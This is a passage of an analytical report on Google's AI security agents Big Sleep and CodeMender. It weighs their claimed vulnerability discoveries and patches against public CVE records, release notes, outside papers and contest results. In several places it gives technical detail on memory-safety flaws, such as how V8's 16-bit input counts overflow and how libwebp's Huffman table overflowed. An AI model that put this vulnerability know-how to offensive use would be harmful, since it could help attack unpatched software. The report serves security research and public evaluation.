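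Later entries in public databases do not settle whether attackers were about to use the flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) shows that CISA listed exploitation as "none" on the day of the announcement. By April 2026 the agency had changed this to "poc", meaning a public proof of concept exists, and it had not recorded any active exploitation when the CVE record was last updated in November 2026. CIRCL also displays a statistical forecast from September 2026 that put the chance of attackers using the flaw within 30 days at about 73%, but the forecast does not show that an attack occurred or what a particular group was planning in June 2025.

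An attack stopped in time would leave no exploitation to record. In its review of 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group counted a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers had exploited it before a patch was public. If Google's account is correct, CVE-2025-6965 does not belong in that count, so databases of exploited flaws can neither confirm nor refute it.

SQLite's developers have not publicly taken a side on Google's claim, and their advisory mentions neither Big Sleep nor an attack. They are generally scornful of CVEs, most of which they think describe bugs with little or no effect on real applications, and they readily dispute particular ones. In their list of CVEs, they dismiss six from 2026 as apparent AI hallucinations and call an older claim of remote code execution misinformation. They raise no such objection to CVE-2025-6965, which suggests that they accept it as a real bug, but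 they describe only a stray read and do not endorse Google's view of how much harm it could do.

### Whether the fix stopped the attack

Even if Google was right about the attackers' plans, a new version of SQLite would not have stopped them everywhere at once, because products that contain SQLite had to adopt the fix first. The National Vulnerability Database lists Apple's operating systems before version 26 as affected, and Apple released version 26 in September 2025, about eleven weeks after SQLite's release. The industrial manufacturer Siemens was still revising its list of affected products in October 2026.

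According to Google, the attackers already knew how to use the flaw. They could still have used it against any vulnerable product if they had a way to run SQL there. The fix would have stopped them if their target updated quickly or if they abandoned the plan after seeing that the flaw was public. Google might also have warned the target directly. It has not said which of these happened, or whether it saw the attackers give up.

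Google's claim that this was a first is also hard to test, because other companies may have used AI to stop attacks without disclosing it. GreyNoise detected attacks on cameras in 2024, but those attempts were already under way, so the case is not a clear counterexample.

Google was more cautious about a similar case in May 2026. It reported that a group had planned to use a zero-day exploit, probably developed with AI, in a large-scale attack, and that Google's discovery of the exploit "may have prevented that from happening". The public evidence on CVE-2025-6965 likewise supports saying that Google may have prevented an attack, but not that it definitely did.

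## The later batches of Big Sleep reports, from 20 flaws to browser engines

After the two single discoveries in SQLite, Google began announcing Big Sleep's results in bulk in August 2025. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security, wrote on X that the company had reported the "first 20 vulnerabilities" the agent had discovered. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* quotes the post, in which Adkins presented the news as part of a "commitment to transparency". The word "first" was imprecise, since Big Sleep had already found both SQLite flaws.

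### The August 2025 batch

Most of the 20 flaws were in open-source software. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* names the audio and video library FFmpeg and the image-editing suite ImageMagick. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* adds the Redis database and describes several others only by function: printer filters, a JavaScript engine for embedding in other programs, a tool that transforms XML documents and a "graphics layer engine". FFmpeg's developers later fell out with Google over its bug reports.

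Google had told the maintainers about every flaw but withheld the details from the public because the flaws were not yet fixed. This is normal practice, but it meant that only Google and the projects could check the claim on the day of the announcement. According to iTnews, all 20 flaws had the same priority for fixing, P2, but their possible impact ranged from low to high.

One of the 20 flaws was probably made public soon afterwards. The "graphics layer engine" sounds like ANGLE, a library that Chrome uses to draw graphics. FreeBSD, an operating-system project that republishes Chrome's release notes, lists a high-severity ANGLE flaw that Big Sleep reported on 30 July 2025, shortly before Adkins's post.

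Royal Hansen, a Google vice-president of engineering, said the flaws came from a large-scale run of the agent. iTnews reported that Big Sleep had found and reproduced them without human intervention. Reproducing a flaw means producing an input that makes the program fail, so the claim covers the work from reading code to triggering the failure. Despite its title, Open Source For You's *Without Human Input, Google’s Big Sleep Finds 20 Open Source Vulnerabilities* states that a human analyst then reviewed and verified the reports before Google sent them.

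That review may have spared the maintainers plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. But it also means the public can't tell how reliable the agent was on its own, because the same batch of 20 would have appeared whether the analyst had thrown out five mistaken reports or five hundred. A Google spokesperson told the magazine that the agent could run thousands of tests in the time a person needs for a few, but a fast agent may still need many tests to find one flaw.

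### The public issue tracker

Walker said in July 2025 that anyone could follow Big Sleep's publicly disclosed vulnerabilities on its issue tracker. Because Big Sleep joined Project Zero's trial of early announcements, the public can learn which product a report concerns well before the technical details appear. This is probably how journalists could describe the software in the August batch while the flaws were still secret.

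Once Google discloses a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, outsiders can read the full report in the bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The report can include the discussion, the patch and a short program that triggers the flaw.

However, like the 2024 SQLite post, a list of disclosed vulnerabilities leaves out failed runs, rejected reports, and the computing and staff time used. Readers therefore can't tell from it how often Big Sleep is right.

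Google's announcements do not give a running total for all projects by severity and state. The most recent detailed count is Groß's, which covers only V8 and includes 441 reports and 45 distinct, fixed vulnerabilities. Chrome's release notes partly fill this gap for 2025, because they give the severity and report date of each flaw credited to Big Sleep.

### Credits in Chrome's release notes

Chrome's notes credit Big Sleep with reporting at least nine flaws between late July and mid-October 2025. Seven were in V8 and two in ANGLE. Chrome's team rated one critical, five high, two medium and one low, and fixed all nine.

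| Flaw | Component | Type | Severity | Reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-8901 | ANGLE | Out-of-bounds write | High | 30 July |
| CVE-2025-9478 | ANGLE | Use after free | Critical | 11 August |
| CVE-2025-12432 | V8 | Race | High | 18 August |
| CVE-2025-11215 | V8 | Off-by-one error | Medium | 19 August |
| CVE-2025-11219 | V8 | Use after free | Low | 19 August |
| CVE-2025-10892 | V8 | Integer overflow | High | 10 September |
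| CVE-2025-12441 | V8 | Out-of-bounds read | Medium | 10 September |
| CVE-2025-12433 | V8 | "Inappropriate implementation" | High | 7 October |
| CVE-2025-12036 | V8 | "Inappropriate implementation" | High | 15 October |

The critical flaw was a use after free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. An attacker may by then have filled that memory with something else. According to GCN's *Chrome ANGLE flaw exposes devices to remote attacks* (2025), a malicious web page could reach the flaw through ordinary graphics features and might then run its own code on the visitor's machine. In a race, two parts of a program handle the same data at once, and the result depends on which gets to it first.

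Fixes for the nine flaws reached users at very different speeds. Chrome fixed CVE-2025-10892 within about two weeks of the report. The race condition that Big Sleep reported on 18 August appears only in the notes for an October release, more than eight weeks later.

These Chrome credits are not independent confirmation, because Google makes both Chrome and Big Sleep. Google (2025) lists Big Sleep under fixes "contributed by external researchers", next to people from other organisations who earned up to $50,000 for a flaw. Big Sleep's reward is "N/A", presumably because Google would be paying itself. The V8 developers, who had to agree that there was something to fix, are a different team from Big Sleep's but work for the same company. The code changes behind the credits are public, however.

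The notes are also a poor guide to how Big Sleep compares with Google's other tools. In its notes for a September release, Google (2025) listed two V8 flaws credited to Big Sleep individually, but grouped its other internal work into a single entry for "internal audits, fuzzing and other initiatives". A fuzzer could have found ten times as many flaws in that release, and the notes would not show the difference.

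A credit shows that a flaw was real and that the vendor fixed it, but not how much the agent did alone, what the work cost or whether somebody else would soon have found the same flaw. That last is a real possibility in V8, where outside researchers were searching the same code at about the same time as Big Sleep. Of the six V8 flaws in the October notes, as FreeBSD reproduces them, Big Sleep reported four and outside researchers reported the other two.

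By 2026 the credits had become less informative. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), from June, attributes a critical flaw to "Google" without naming a tool. Big Sleep had also begun to check new code before release. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), a post by the Chrome security team, describes Big Sleep and CodeMender as part of an automatic check that runs every 24 hours on all code changes. The team says the check blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities in May 2026, one of them critical. Google promises public documentation only for security bugs that reach Chrome's stable version, so flaws caught before then need not appear in release notes.

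The same post reports that Chrome fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions together. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* attributes this to a Gemini-based system that the Chrome team built in early 2026, which also found the 13-year-old flaw. Readers can easily confuse this system with Big Sleep, but the two are separate. Crediting the new system with the whole increase is also too generous, because the Chrome team received more outside bug reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025, and it credits AI-written repairs for much of the faster pace. The team does not say how many of the 1,072 bugs came from any one source.

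### CVE-2025-10892 and the flaw next door

CVE-2025-10892 is the best-documented of the nine Chrome flaws, because two researchers outside Google analysed it and used it to find another. Wiz's *CVE-2025-10892* dates Big Sleep's report to 10 September 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10892* (2025) gives the flaw a high CVSS score of 8.8 and describes an attacker who corrupts memory by getting someone to open a prepared web page. That is much easier than getting an application to run SQL of the attacker's choosing, as the SQLite flaws required.

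V8 contains several compilers, which turn a web page's JavaScript into machine code. One of them, Maglev, represents the program as a network of operations. It records each operation's number of inputs in a 16-bit field, which can hold at most 65,535.

That is normally enough, but JavaScript has generator functions, which can pause and resume later. When one pauses, Maglev creates an operation that saves all the function's local variables. Each variable counts as an input, and two more inputs are always present. A function with 65,534 local variables reaches 65,536 inputs, which the field stores as 0 because it keeps only the lowest 16 bits. Later stages of the compiler then use the wrong number. The flaw closely resembles CVE-2025-6965 in SQLite, where a number also outgrew a 16-bit field and only debug builds contained the assertion that would have caught it.

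*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, a system that starts from old bugs such as this one and runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. One agent reads the old report and works out the underlying mistake. A second searches the code for places where the same mistake might occur and writes a hypothesis for each. A third tries to write a program that triggers the suspected flaw, and a fourth reruns the program and rejects weak evidence. Park and Yun reproduced every result themselves before reporting it.

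Starting from Big Sleep's bug, AFuzz found that Turboshaft, another compiler component in V8, also kept its input counts in 16 bits, though the way to overflow the count was quite different. Turboshaft handles WebAssembly, a compact language for programs that run in a browser, and WebAssembly has an instruction that jumps to one of many listed destinations. AFuzz's test program has two such lists, one in each branch of an if-statement. Each list has 33,000 entries, and all the entries in both lists lead to the same point. The operation at that point needs one input for each way of reaching it, so it needs 66,000, which a 16-bit field stores as 464.

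Google fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-2649, and paid $11,000 for it. The same Big Sleep report led AFuzz to a second vulnerability, an integer overflow that earned another $5,000.

This is the most useful outside evidence about Big Sleep's V8 work. It confirms that the agent's report described a real mistake well enough for outside researchers to build on it. Park and Yun ran AFuzz between February and April 2026, so the related flaw had stayed in V8 for at least about five months after Big Sleep's report. Google built Big Sleep for variant analysis, yet in that time neither the agent nor the developers who repaired Maglev had dealt with the same mistake in the neighbouring component.

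This does not show that AFuzz is better than Big Sleep, because nobody has run the two systems on the same code with the same budget. Park and Yun had a newer model, and Google has not said whether it ever used Big Sleep to look for bugs related to this one. Later searches also tend to find bugs that earlier ones missed. Park and Yun ran the fuzzer Fuzzilli on V8 for 72 hours and found nothing, but three days is a short trial, and Fuzzilli did much better in Groß's six-month comparison.

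### The objection that Google has not published the design

Park and Yun say they could not make a proper comparison because Google does not disclose Big Sleep's architecture. David and Gervais had made the same complaint in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025), writing that Big Sleep "remains closed-source without technical details", which in their view prevents independent verification and holds back research.

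Glazunov and Brand had described Naptime's tools and its method of checking results in 2024, and the SQLite post included extracts from the agent's run, so "without technical details" is overstated. But those accounts concern a prototype and one early experiment. They do not explain how Google selected the projects in the August 2025 batch, what starting material the agent received, or which parts of the design had changed by then.

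The material an agent starts from affects how many bugs it finds. Park and Yun tested AFuzz with and without old bugs to start from, at three settings and with about $1,000 for each test. It found three, two and four real bugs with the old bugs, and one, one and none without them. These numbers are small, but AFuzz found more with the old bugs at all three settings. Finding a flaw after reading about a similar one is easier than finding one from nothing, and Google has seldom said which of these Big Sleep did when crediting it with a flaw.

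Other companies are just as secretive. David and Gervais make nearly the same complaint about XBOW, which sells automated security testing. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) notes that the firm AISLE has reported more than 100 CVEs without publishing its design or its rate of false reports.

A table of runs, rejected reports and costs would give attackers very little, so there is hardly any case for keeping it secret. There is a reasonable case for keeping the agent itself private, since anyone could use a working copy against software that nobody has repaired yet. David and Gervais released their own code, and argue that attackers probably have such tools already or are building them. Park and Yun also published their design, but warned that attackers could use the same techniques and that defenders still depend on people to check the results.

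Google does not appear to have answered either paper directly, but it has since become somewhat more open. The Chrome team's July 2026 post describes parts of its newer system, including a store of Chrome's past vulnerabilities and code history, files in which developers explain what an attacker can and cannot control, and a "critic" agent that uses those files. The team also runs the system over the same code several times, because a model may find on one attempt what it missed on another. Google says the system has fewer false positives but gives no figures, and the post does not describe Big Sleep. Groß's comparison on V8, which does cover Big Sleep and publishes counts unfavorable to it, is the closest thing to an answer so far.

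### Why a number of bugs is not a success rate

The figure of 20 vulnerabilities is the numerator of a success rate without the denominator. Two hypothetical agents could each find 20 real flaws, and their makers could issue identical press releases, even if the agents' success rates were very different.

| Invented example | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200 | 20,000 |
| Suspected flaws that people had to check | 25 | 400 |
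| Real flaws | 20 | 20 |
| Real flaws per 1,000 runs | 100 | 1 |
| Share of suspected flaws that were real | 80% | 5% |
| Checking time, at two hours each | 50 hours | 800 hours |
| Computing cost | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Computing cost per real flaw | $500 | $50,000 |

A volunteer project could use Agent A on its own. Agent B makes sense only for an organisation with a large budget and a staff of analysts, and without them it would send maintainers more mistaken reports than they could handle. Hansen described the August batch as a large-scale run, which fits either agent.

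The figures in outside papers vary widely. In one test, Park and Yun gave AFuzz 100 old bugs to start from, and it found nine real bugs and made one false report, for $2,846. A simpler version with a single agent found eight, also with one false report, for $1,189. David and Gervais spent an average of $3.67 per application on ten open-source web applications and found 19 flaws. They also named the four applications in which they found nothing, which a list of discoveries would leave out. Web applications are a very different target from a browser engine, so the two sets of costs are not comparable, and neither shows what Big Sleep costs Google.

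The number of runs also matters. Park and Yun took 21 starting points that had already led AFuzz to a bug and ran each five more times. Even with the best version of the system, only 32 of the 105 new runs found the bug again. An agent with those odds looks unreliable after one attempt and quite good after ten, and a reader who sees only the final list of bugs cannot tell how many attempts were made.

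Many suspected flaws can be rejected before anyone files a report. Agarwal describes a 31-day period in which AI agents proposed about 171 possible flaws in several software projects, and a review process, also built largely from AI agents, rejected about 79% of them. In the worst case, more than 80 agents agreed on a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, but one practical test showed that it did not exist. Big Sleep has long required that kind of test, so its share of false candidates may well be much lower. Google has not published that share for the August batch.

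Groß's numbers give the closest figure to a rate for Big Sleep itself, about one distinct, fixed vulnerability for every ten reports filed. But the figure excludes any weaker candidates dropped before filing, and it covers a single project whose developers work for the same company as the agent's developers. Volunteer maintainers therefore can't assume the same rate for the Big Sleep reports they receive.

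## CodeMender's first 72 fixes and its changes to libwebp

Someone has to write a fix for every flaw that Big Sleep reports, and the fix can be incomplete, as it was in V8 when the developers corrected a mistake in Maglev but not the same mistake in Turboshaft. Google DeepMind built CodeMender to do much of this work. In their October 2025 announcement, Popa and Flynn reported two main results: 72 fixes that open-source projects had accepted, and changes to libwebp, a widely used library for WebP images. They said the libwebp changes would have made a well-known 2023 vulnerability impossible to exploit.

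### From a crash to a reviewed patch

CodeMender runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think models, which spend extra time reasoning before they answer. It first looks for the root cause of a flaw, which may be far from where the program crashes.

In one of Google's examples, the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, meaning that the program had gone past the end of a block of memory it had requested while running. The cause was in the code that read XML, a text format in which elements sit inside other elements. A program reading XML has to track which elements are still open, usually by adding each one to a list when it opens and removing it when it closes. This program managed its list incorrectly, which later caused the overflow. A length check at the point of the crash might have stopped that crash without fixing the list. CodeMender found the cause using debugger output and a code search,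 and its patch changed only a few lines.

In a second example, the flaw involved an object's lifetime, the period during which a program may safely use a piece of memory. To fix it, CodeMender had to modify the custom system that generated some of the project's C code.

Like Naptime, CodeMender has a debugger and a code browser, and it can also fuzz the program. It has these further tools for finding causes and checking patches:

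| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Static analysis | Examines the code without running it, for example to trace where a value can come from |
| Dynamic analysis | Observes the program as it runs, for example to catch writes outside the permitted memory |
| Differential testing | Runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results |
| SMT solver | Calculates whether any values could meet a set of conditions, such as an index larger than its array |
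| Model acting as a judge | Reads the old and new code and decides whether the program still behaves the same way |

If a check fails, CodeMender revises the patch and tries again. Popa and Flynn show it recovering from a compilation error and rewriting a function after the judge reported that the function's behaviour had changed. The checks differ in strength. A solver can rule out a particular error for every possible input, but only if someone has described the error and the code correctly. The judge is a language model and can be wrong in the same way as the model that wrote the patch.

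People at Google were still reviewing patches in July 2026, when *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) described this review as a temporary measure for OSS-Fuzz projects. In the commercial version, the customer's developers approve each patch, according to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026).

### The figure of 72

Popa and Flynn say that some of the projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code, but they name only libwebp. They also do not list the code changes or any CVE numbers for the fixes. With these details, outsiders could check the 72 accepted changes quite easily.

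They also leave out how many patches CodeMender wrote, how many Google's reviewers discarded and how many the projects turned down. They say only that projects had accepted "many" of the submitted patches, so others were presumably still waiting or had been unsuccessful. Without a list of the 72 fixes, nobody outside Google can check whether maintainers later reversed or had to repair any of them. The total shows that CodeMender and its reviewers could together produce about 12 acceptable patches a month, but like Big Sleep's 20 flaws, it is not a success rate.

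It is also unclear what counted as a fix. The libwebp work added safety checks to existing code and did not repair newly found flaws. The commit log of libwebp (2025) contains nine such changes by Arman Hasanzadeh between 19 August and 17 September 2025. If Google counted each one, they would make up an eighth of the 72 fixes.

Popa and Flynn promised technical papers "in the coming months", but none appears to have come out. *Look Here, Then Decide*, a November 2026 paper on finding memory-safety flaws with small models, still cites the original blog post for CodeMender. An article reposted on longform.social complained that Google had revealed nothing about the agent's performance since its launch. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* credits Big Sleep and CodeMender with "incredible success" in protecting the company's own systems, which is separate from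 how outside projects received the patches.

### Adding bounds checks to libwebp

The libwebp changes are the part of CodeMender's early work that outsiders can examine in detail. They use `-fbounds-safety`, a Clang compiler option that makes C programs check memory accesses. An ordinary C pointer contains only an address, so the compiler cannot determine how many items are stored there. With this option, programmers annotate pointers with this number, and the compiler inserts a check wherever it cannot confirm in advance that an access is safe.

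For example, the function `ReplicateValue`, in the current version of a file that Joshi (2012) first wrote, copies one value into regularly spaced places in a table. If the spacing (`step`) is 2 and the end point (`end`) is 8, it writes to positions 6, 4, 2 and 0. The table's annotation is `WEBP_COUNTED_BY(end - step + 1)`, which here is 8 − 2 + 1 = 7 entries, numbered 0 to 6.

If the caller supplies a table with room for only five entries, numbered 0 to 4, then without the check the function's first write goes to position 6 and overwrites whatever the program keeps there. The check compares the seven entries needed with the five available and halts the program before it writes anything.

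Switching the option on takes a lot of work, because the compiler assumes that a pointer without an annotation leads to a single item. The libwebp contributor mxms (2025) gave an example in *Add WEBP_ENABLE_FBOUNDS_SAFETY to CMakeLists.txt*. The compiler rejected code that copied four bytes from a pointer it treated as leading to only one. Someone has to work through such errors one at a time, find out how large each piece of memory is and sometimes rearrange the surrounding code. This suits an agent well because the work is tedious and the compiler gives quick feedback.

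Hasanzadeh's commit messages explain the reasoning behind each annotation at length. One traces an image buffer back through the calling functions to where the program reserves width × height bytes for it. It also notes that the function accepts a separate row length but partly relies on it equaling the width. The next day James Zern, another developer, removed the unneeded parameter.

None of the nine messages mentions CodeMender. The evidence for the connection is the subject, the dates and the names, since Popa and Flynn credit both Hasanzadeh and Zern in their announcement. Zern also merged the changes into libwebp's main code. Because libwebp is a Google project and Zern is credited with CodeMender, the merges don't independently confirm that outside maintainers found the work useful. Anyone can still read the code and judge its quality.

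### Whether the checks would have stopped CVE-2023-4863

An attacker used CVE-2023-4863, a heap buffer overflow in libwebp, as part of a zero-click exploit for iPhones, which works without the victim doing anything. Popa and Flynn said the annotations would have made this overflow, and most others in the annotated code, "unexploitable forever".

The flaw was in `BuildHuffmanTable`, which builds a lookup table for decompressing an image. The size of the table depends on the image file. Before the repair, a file with unusual, unbalanced codes could need a larger table than the program had reserved, and the function wrote past the end of the reserved memory. Android's *Fix OOB write in BuildHuffmanTable* describes the 2023 repair. The program now runs the function once to check the data and, if the table is too small, reserves more memory before filling it.

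A bounds check could have stopped the bad write, but only by halting the program. That is far better than letting an attacker run code on the phone, but anyone who could send the image could still crash the program that opened it, perhaps repeatedly. "Unexploitable" is a fair description if it means that attackers can't run their own code, which is the danger Popa and Flynn had in mind.

The larger difficulty is that a check protects memory only if it uses the correct size. In the current file, the table's address comes from a pointer that moves through a larger block of memory. libwebp's *Add fbounds-safety annotations in huffman_utils.c/.h* explains that the space left after this pointer could not be stated in the data structure without breaking compatibility with other programs. The developers marked the pointer as unsafe, and the code instead gives the compiler a number of entries to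 assume, which the compiler does not verify.

The number is the size the table needs, calculated from the image, not the amount of memory the program has reserved. A separate handwritten test, part of the 2023 repair, compares the two. An image might need a table of 700 entries when the program has reserved memory for only 650. If a programmer had removed the test by mistake, the compiler would still assume 700 entries and let the program write 50 entries past the reserved memory.

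At this point in the code, then, the annotations would not catch a straightforward repeat of the 2023 mistake, though they would catch others, such as a miscalculated position beyond the 700 entries. An annotation based on the memory reserved would also have stopped the original overflow, and Popa and Flynn may have meant this kind. They could have shown whether their annotations would have stopped the overflow by adding them to the vulnerable 2023 version and running a malicious image through it, but their announcement does not report such a test.

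The developers have since improved the annotations. In the August 2025 version, the compiler also had to accept the sizes at the calls to `ReplicateValue` without checking them. The current file passes the table directly, so the compiler can check those calls against the table's stated size.

### Merged but not in a numbered release

The annotations reached libwebp's main code, but covered only part of it when Google announced CodeMender. Early work concentrated on a directory of shared utilities that includes `BuildHuffmanTable`. In August, *Apply "default unsafe" annotation across webputils* (mxms, 2025) made the compiler treat every pointer in those files as unsafe until somebody annotated it. Preparation of the main decoder began on 25 October, almost three weeks after the announcement. *Fix -fbounds-safety errors in dec* (Hasanzadeh, 2025) added annotations to several pointers there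 on 1 December.

The changes had not appeared in an official release by September 2026. The newest version in the release notes from libwebp (2025) was still 1.6.0, dated 30 June 2025, before the annotation work started in July. Programs that use only numbered releases therefore did not have the changes.

Programs that take the main code directly get the annotations, but the checks are an optional setting. In July 2025, mxms demonstrated the checks with a compiler built from the Swift project's version of LLVM, which includes Clang. With the setting off, the annotations are not meant to change how the program behaves. Popa and Flynn do not say whether Google has turned the checks on in Chrome, Android or any other product.

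Old copies of libwebp inside other software are a further gap. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58586* (2026) warned that Image::WebP, an add-on for the Perl programming language, still included libwebp 0.3.0 from 2013. Its users remained vulnerable to CVE-2023-4863 almost three years after the fix, and updating libwebp elsewhere on their machines did not help because the add-on had its own copy. CodeMender's annotations cannot protect them either until someone replaces that copy.

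### How often a patch that passes its tests is wrong

The usual automatic test of a security patch is to rerun the input that caused the crash and check whether the program still crashes. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that a patch may pass this test by blocking that one input, while other inputs can still trigger the same defect. Running the project's own tests or fuzzing nearby inputs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Expert review is usually reliable but takes too much work to cover a large backlog.

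*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 213 repair tasks built from past flaws in 32 real C and C++ projects. The researchers chose flaws whose correct repair lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent could not find the right place just by reading that list. To stop models from repeating repairs seen in training, they moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code. They prepared a correct patch for each task by hand.

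An agent received the project, the crashing input and the crash report, and could normally spend up to $5 per task. To solve the task, its patch had to pass two kinds of test. The researchers fuzzed the vulnerable program to find other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and the patch had to stop all of them. They also ran harmless inputs and the project's unit tests, and the patched program had to behave like the correctly patched version.

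| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Stopped all the crashing inputs | Kept normal behaviour | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |

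For the first two agents in the table, about 40% of the patches that stopped the original crash failed a later test. Testing only the original input exaggerated the solve rate by a factor of 1.83 on average across all 11 agents. Multiplying the spending limit by five made little difference, and 67 of the tasks were solved by no agent.

An older flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows how such a patch goes wrong. When a function call had 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler was supposed to pack them into an array. Because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes didn't, and the part of mruby that ran the program then read a single value as if it were an array. The developers corrected the condition. An agent instead added a check in the function that crashed, which stopped the reported crash but left a similar array operation open to the same error.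 The check could also let some harmless programs silently produce wrong results.

In Google's XML example, the crash also occurs in a different place from its cause, and Google reports that CodeMender handled it correctly. But Google selected this one example, while Shen and colleagues also counted failures.

Their failure rates do not carry over directly to CodeMender, which they did not test. They picked difficult flaws, so results should be better on an ordinary collection of bugs. CodeMender also checks patches with more than a single crashing input, and its differential testing checks for the kind of behaviour changes that many of these patches introduced. In 2025, human reviewers also checked its patches. The two Gemini models ran in OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, so their scores do not measure what Google's own tools would add.

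The study does give a reason to doubt that every accepted patch is correct. While preparing their tasks, Shen and colleagues found that some human-written patches labelled as security fixes had not removed the root cause. Maintainers can also accept an incomplete patch from CodeMender, and Google's count of 72 fixes does not show whether any were incomplete.

In the 1Password study, which found low success rates, Mierczuk and colleagues let the models write a patch in one attempt, revise it after feedback from a checking tool, or explore freely. The models often closed only some of the vulnerable paths. The study's six hard flaws are too few to establish a general failure rate. The researchers recommend close supervision by engineers who know the particular project. Google's reviewers may know a lot about security without knowing the project that well, in which case the maintainers still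 have to provide that knowledge.

### Patching in the AI Cyber Challenge final

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 had a known number of flaws and a public record of how each system did, both of which Google's figure lacks. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK*, using the organisers' database and the code of all seven finalists. CodeMender was not one of the finalists, though Google supported the contest as one of its AI providers.

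The scored part had 63 known flaws in open-source projects, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of these by hand so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in language model credit. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and according to *PatchIsland* (2026), the teams could not interact with them after the start.

A patch earned 3 to 6 points, depending on how quickly it was submitted, while an input that demonstrated a flaw earned 1 or 2. The patch had to stop the crashing inputs that all the teams had found and keep the program working. The organisers also inspected the patches by hand afterwards.

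| Team | Points for patches | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 4.9 | 9.6 |

Most teams had more than 75% of their submitted patches accepted as valid, but Theori had only 31.7% accepted and Fuzzing Brain 23.3%. Both had sent bursts of invalid patches on a few challenges. The points also reflect how reliably each system kept running. Two systems probably faltered when one project needed about a terabyte of disk space, and 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a fault in its submission software.

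Team Atlanta, which won the contest, reports in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that its system produced plausible patches for 42 flaws and that 31 patches were correct, which it gives as a success rate of 72.1%. The team could not tell which patches had failed because the organisers did not release their detailed findings. Shen and colleagues, citing the study of the contest, report that between 16% and 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code were wrong despite passing every automatic check.

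These systems checked their patches much as CodeMender does. All seven rebuilt the program and reran the crashing input, and six also ran the project's tests. Three used a language model to judge patches, and two fuzzed the repaired program. Such checks help, but the contest shows that a well-funded system can apply them and still submit a substantial share of wrong patches. Models have improved since August 2025, and CodeMender may well do better than the finalists. The organisers are releasing the challenges and the finalists' systems, so Google could run CodeMender on the same 63 flaws and publish the score.

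## FFmpeg's complaint about bug reports, and Google's move to sending fixes

Google pays the developers who repair the flaws that Big Sleep finds in Chrome. Most of the flaws in the August 2025 batch were in open-source software, which volunteers often have to repair. That October, the volunteers behind the media library FFmpeg complained publicly that Google was finding flaws in their code and leaving the fixes to them. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* lists Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and the VLC media player among the products that use FFmpeg, and notes that volunteers write almost all of its code.

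### A flaw in a decoder for old game videos

The complaint concerned a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a video format that LucasArts used in games such as *Rebel Assault II* (1995). The news reports did not give the flaw's CVE number, but the best match is CVE-2025-59734.

Some Smush videos store a picture and show it again later. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, the decoder skipped stored pictures with an invalid size but kept their data. When the video called for such a picture again, the decoder shifted its position and tried again. This time it could set up new memory for the video and free the block that held the stored data, while still reading from that block. It finally wrote four bytes into the freed block, which could damage the program's records of which memory is in use. Attackers can sometimes exploit that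 kind of damage.

Niedermayer (2025) proposed a fix in *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack (PR #20306)* on 21 August 2025 and credited Big Sleep with finding the bug. Lauss (2025) rewrote part of the fix in *avcodec/sanm*, and the result entered FFmpeg's main code less than four hours after the proposal. The change notes list three video files that triggered the bug, all under Big Sleep's report number. So the report apparently came with working test cases, and FFmpeg's developers treated it as a real bug two months before the public dispute.

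The security flaw was not limited to particular frames of *Rebel Assault II*, since an attacker would build a file specially to trigger it. Press coverage made it sound more obscure than it was. It's FOSS reported that the flaw affected the game's first 10 to 20 frames, and TechSpot wrote that it was limited to the initial frames. That detail probably belongs to a different patch. The 30 October post that It's FOSS reproduces describes a fix for decoding those frames and does not mention security. FFmpeg's commit history contains a 4 November change that slightly blurs the outline of a visual effect in "10-20 frames" of the game.

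Although the game is decades old, the faulty code was probably about five months old when Big Sleep reported it. In March 2025 Lauss proposed patches that added the store-and-fetch feature for the oldest Smush videos, and the mistake probably came in with them. TechSpot also placed the flaw deep in a "decades-old codebase", which is probably wrong about the code at fault.

### The volunteers' case

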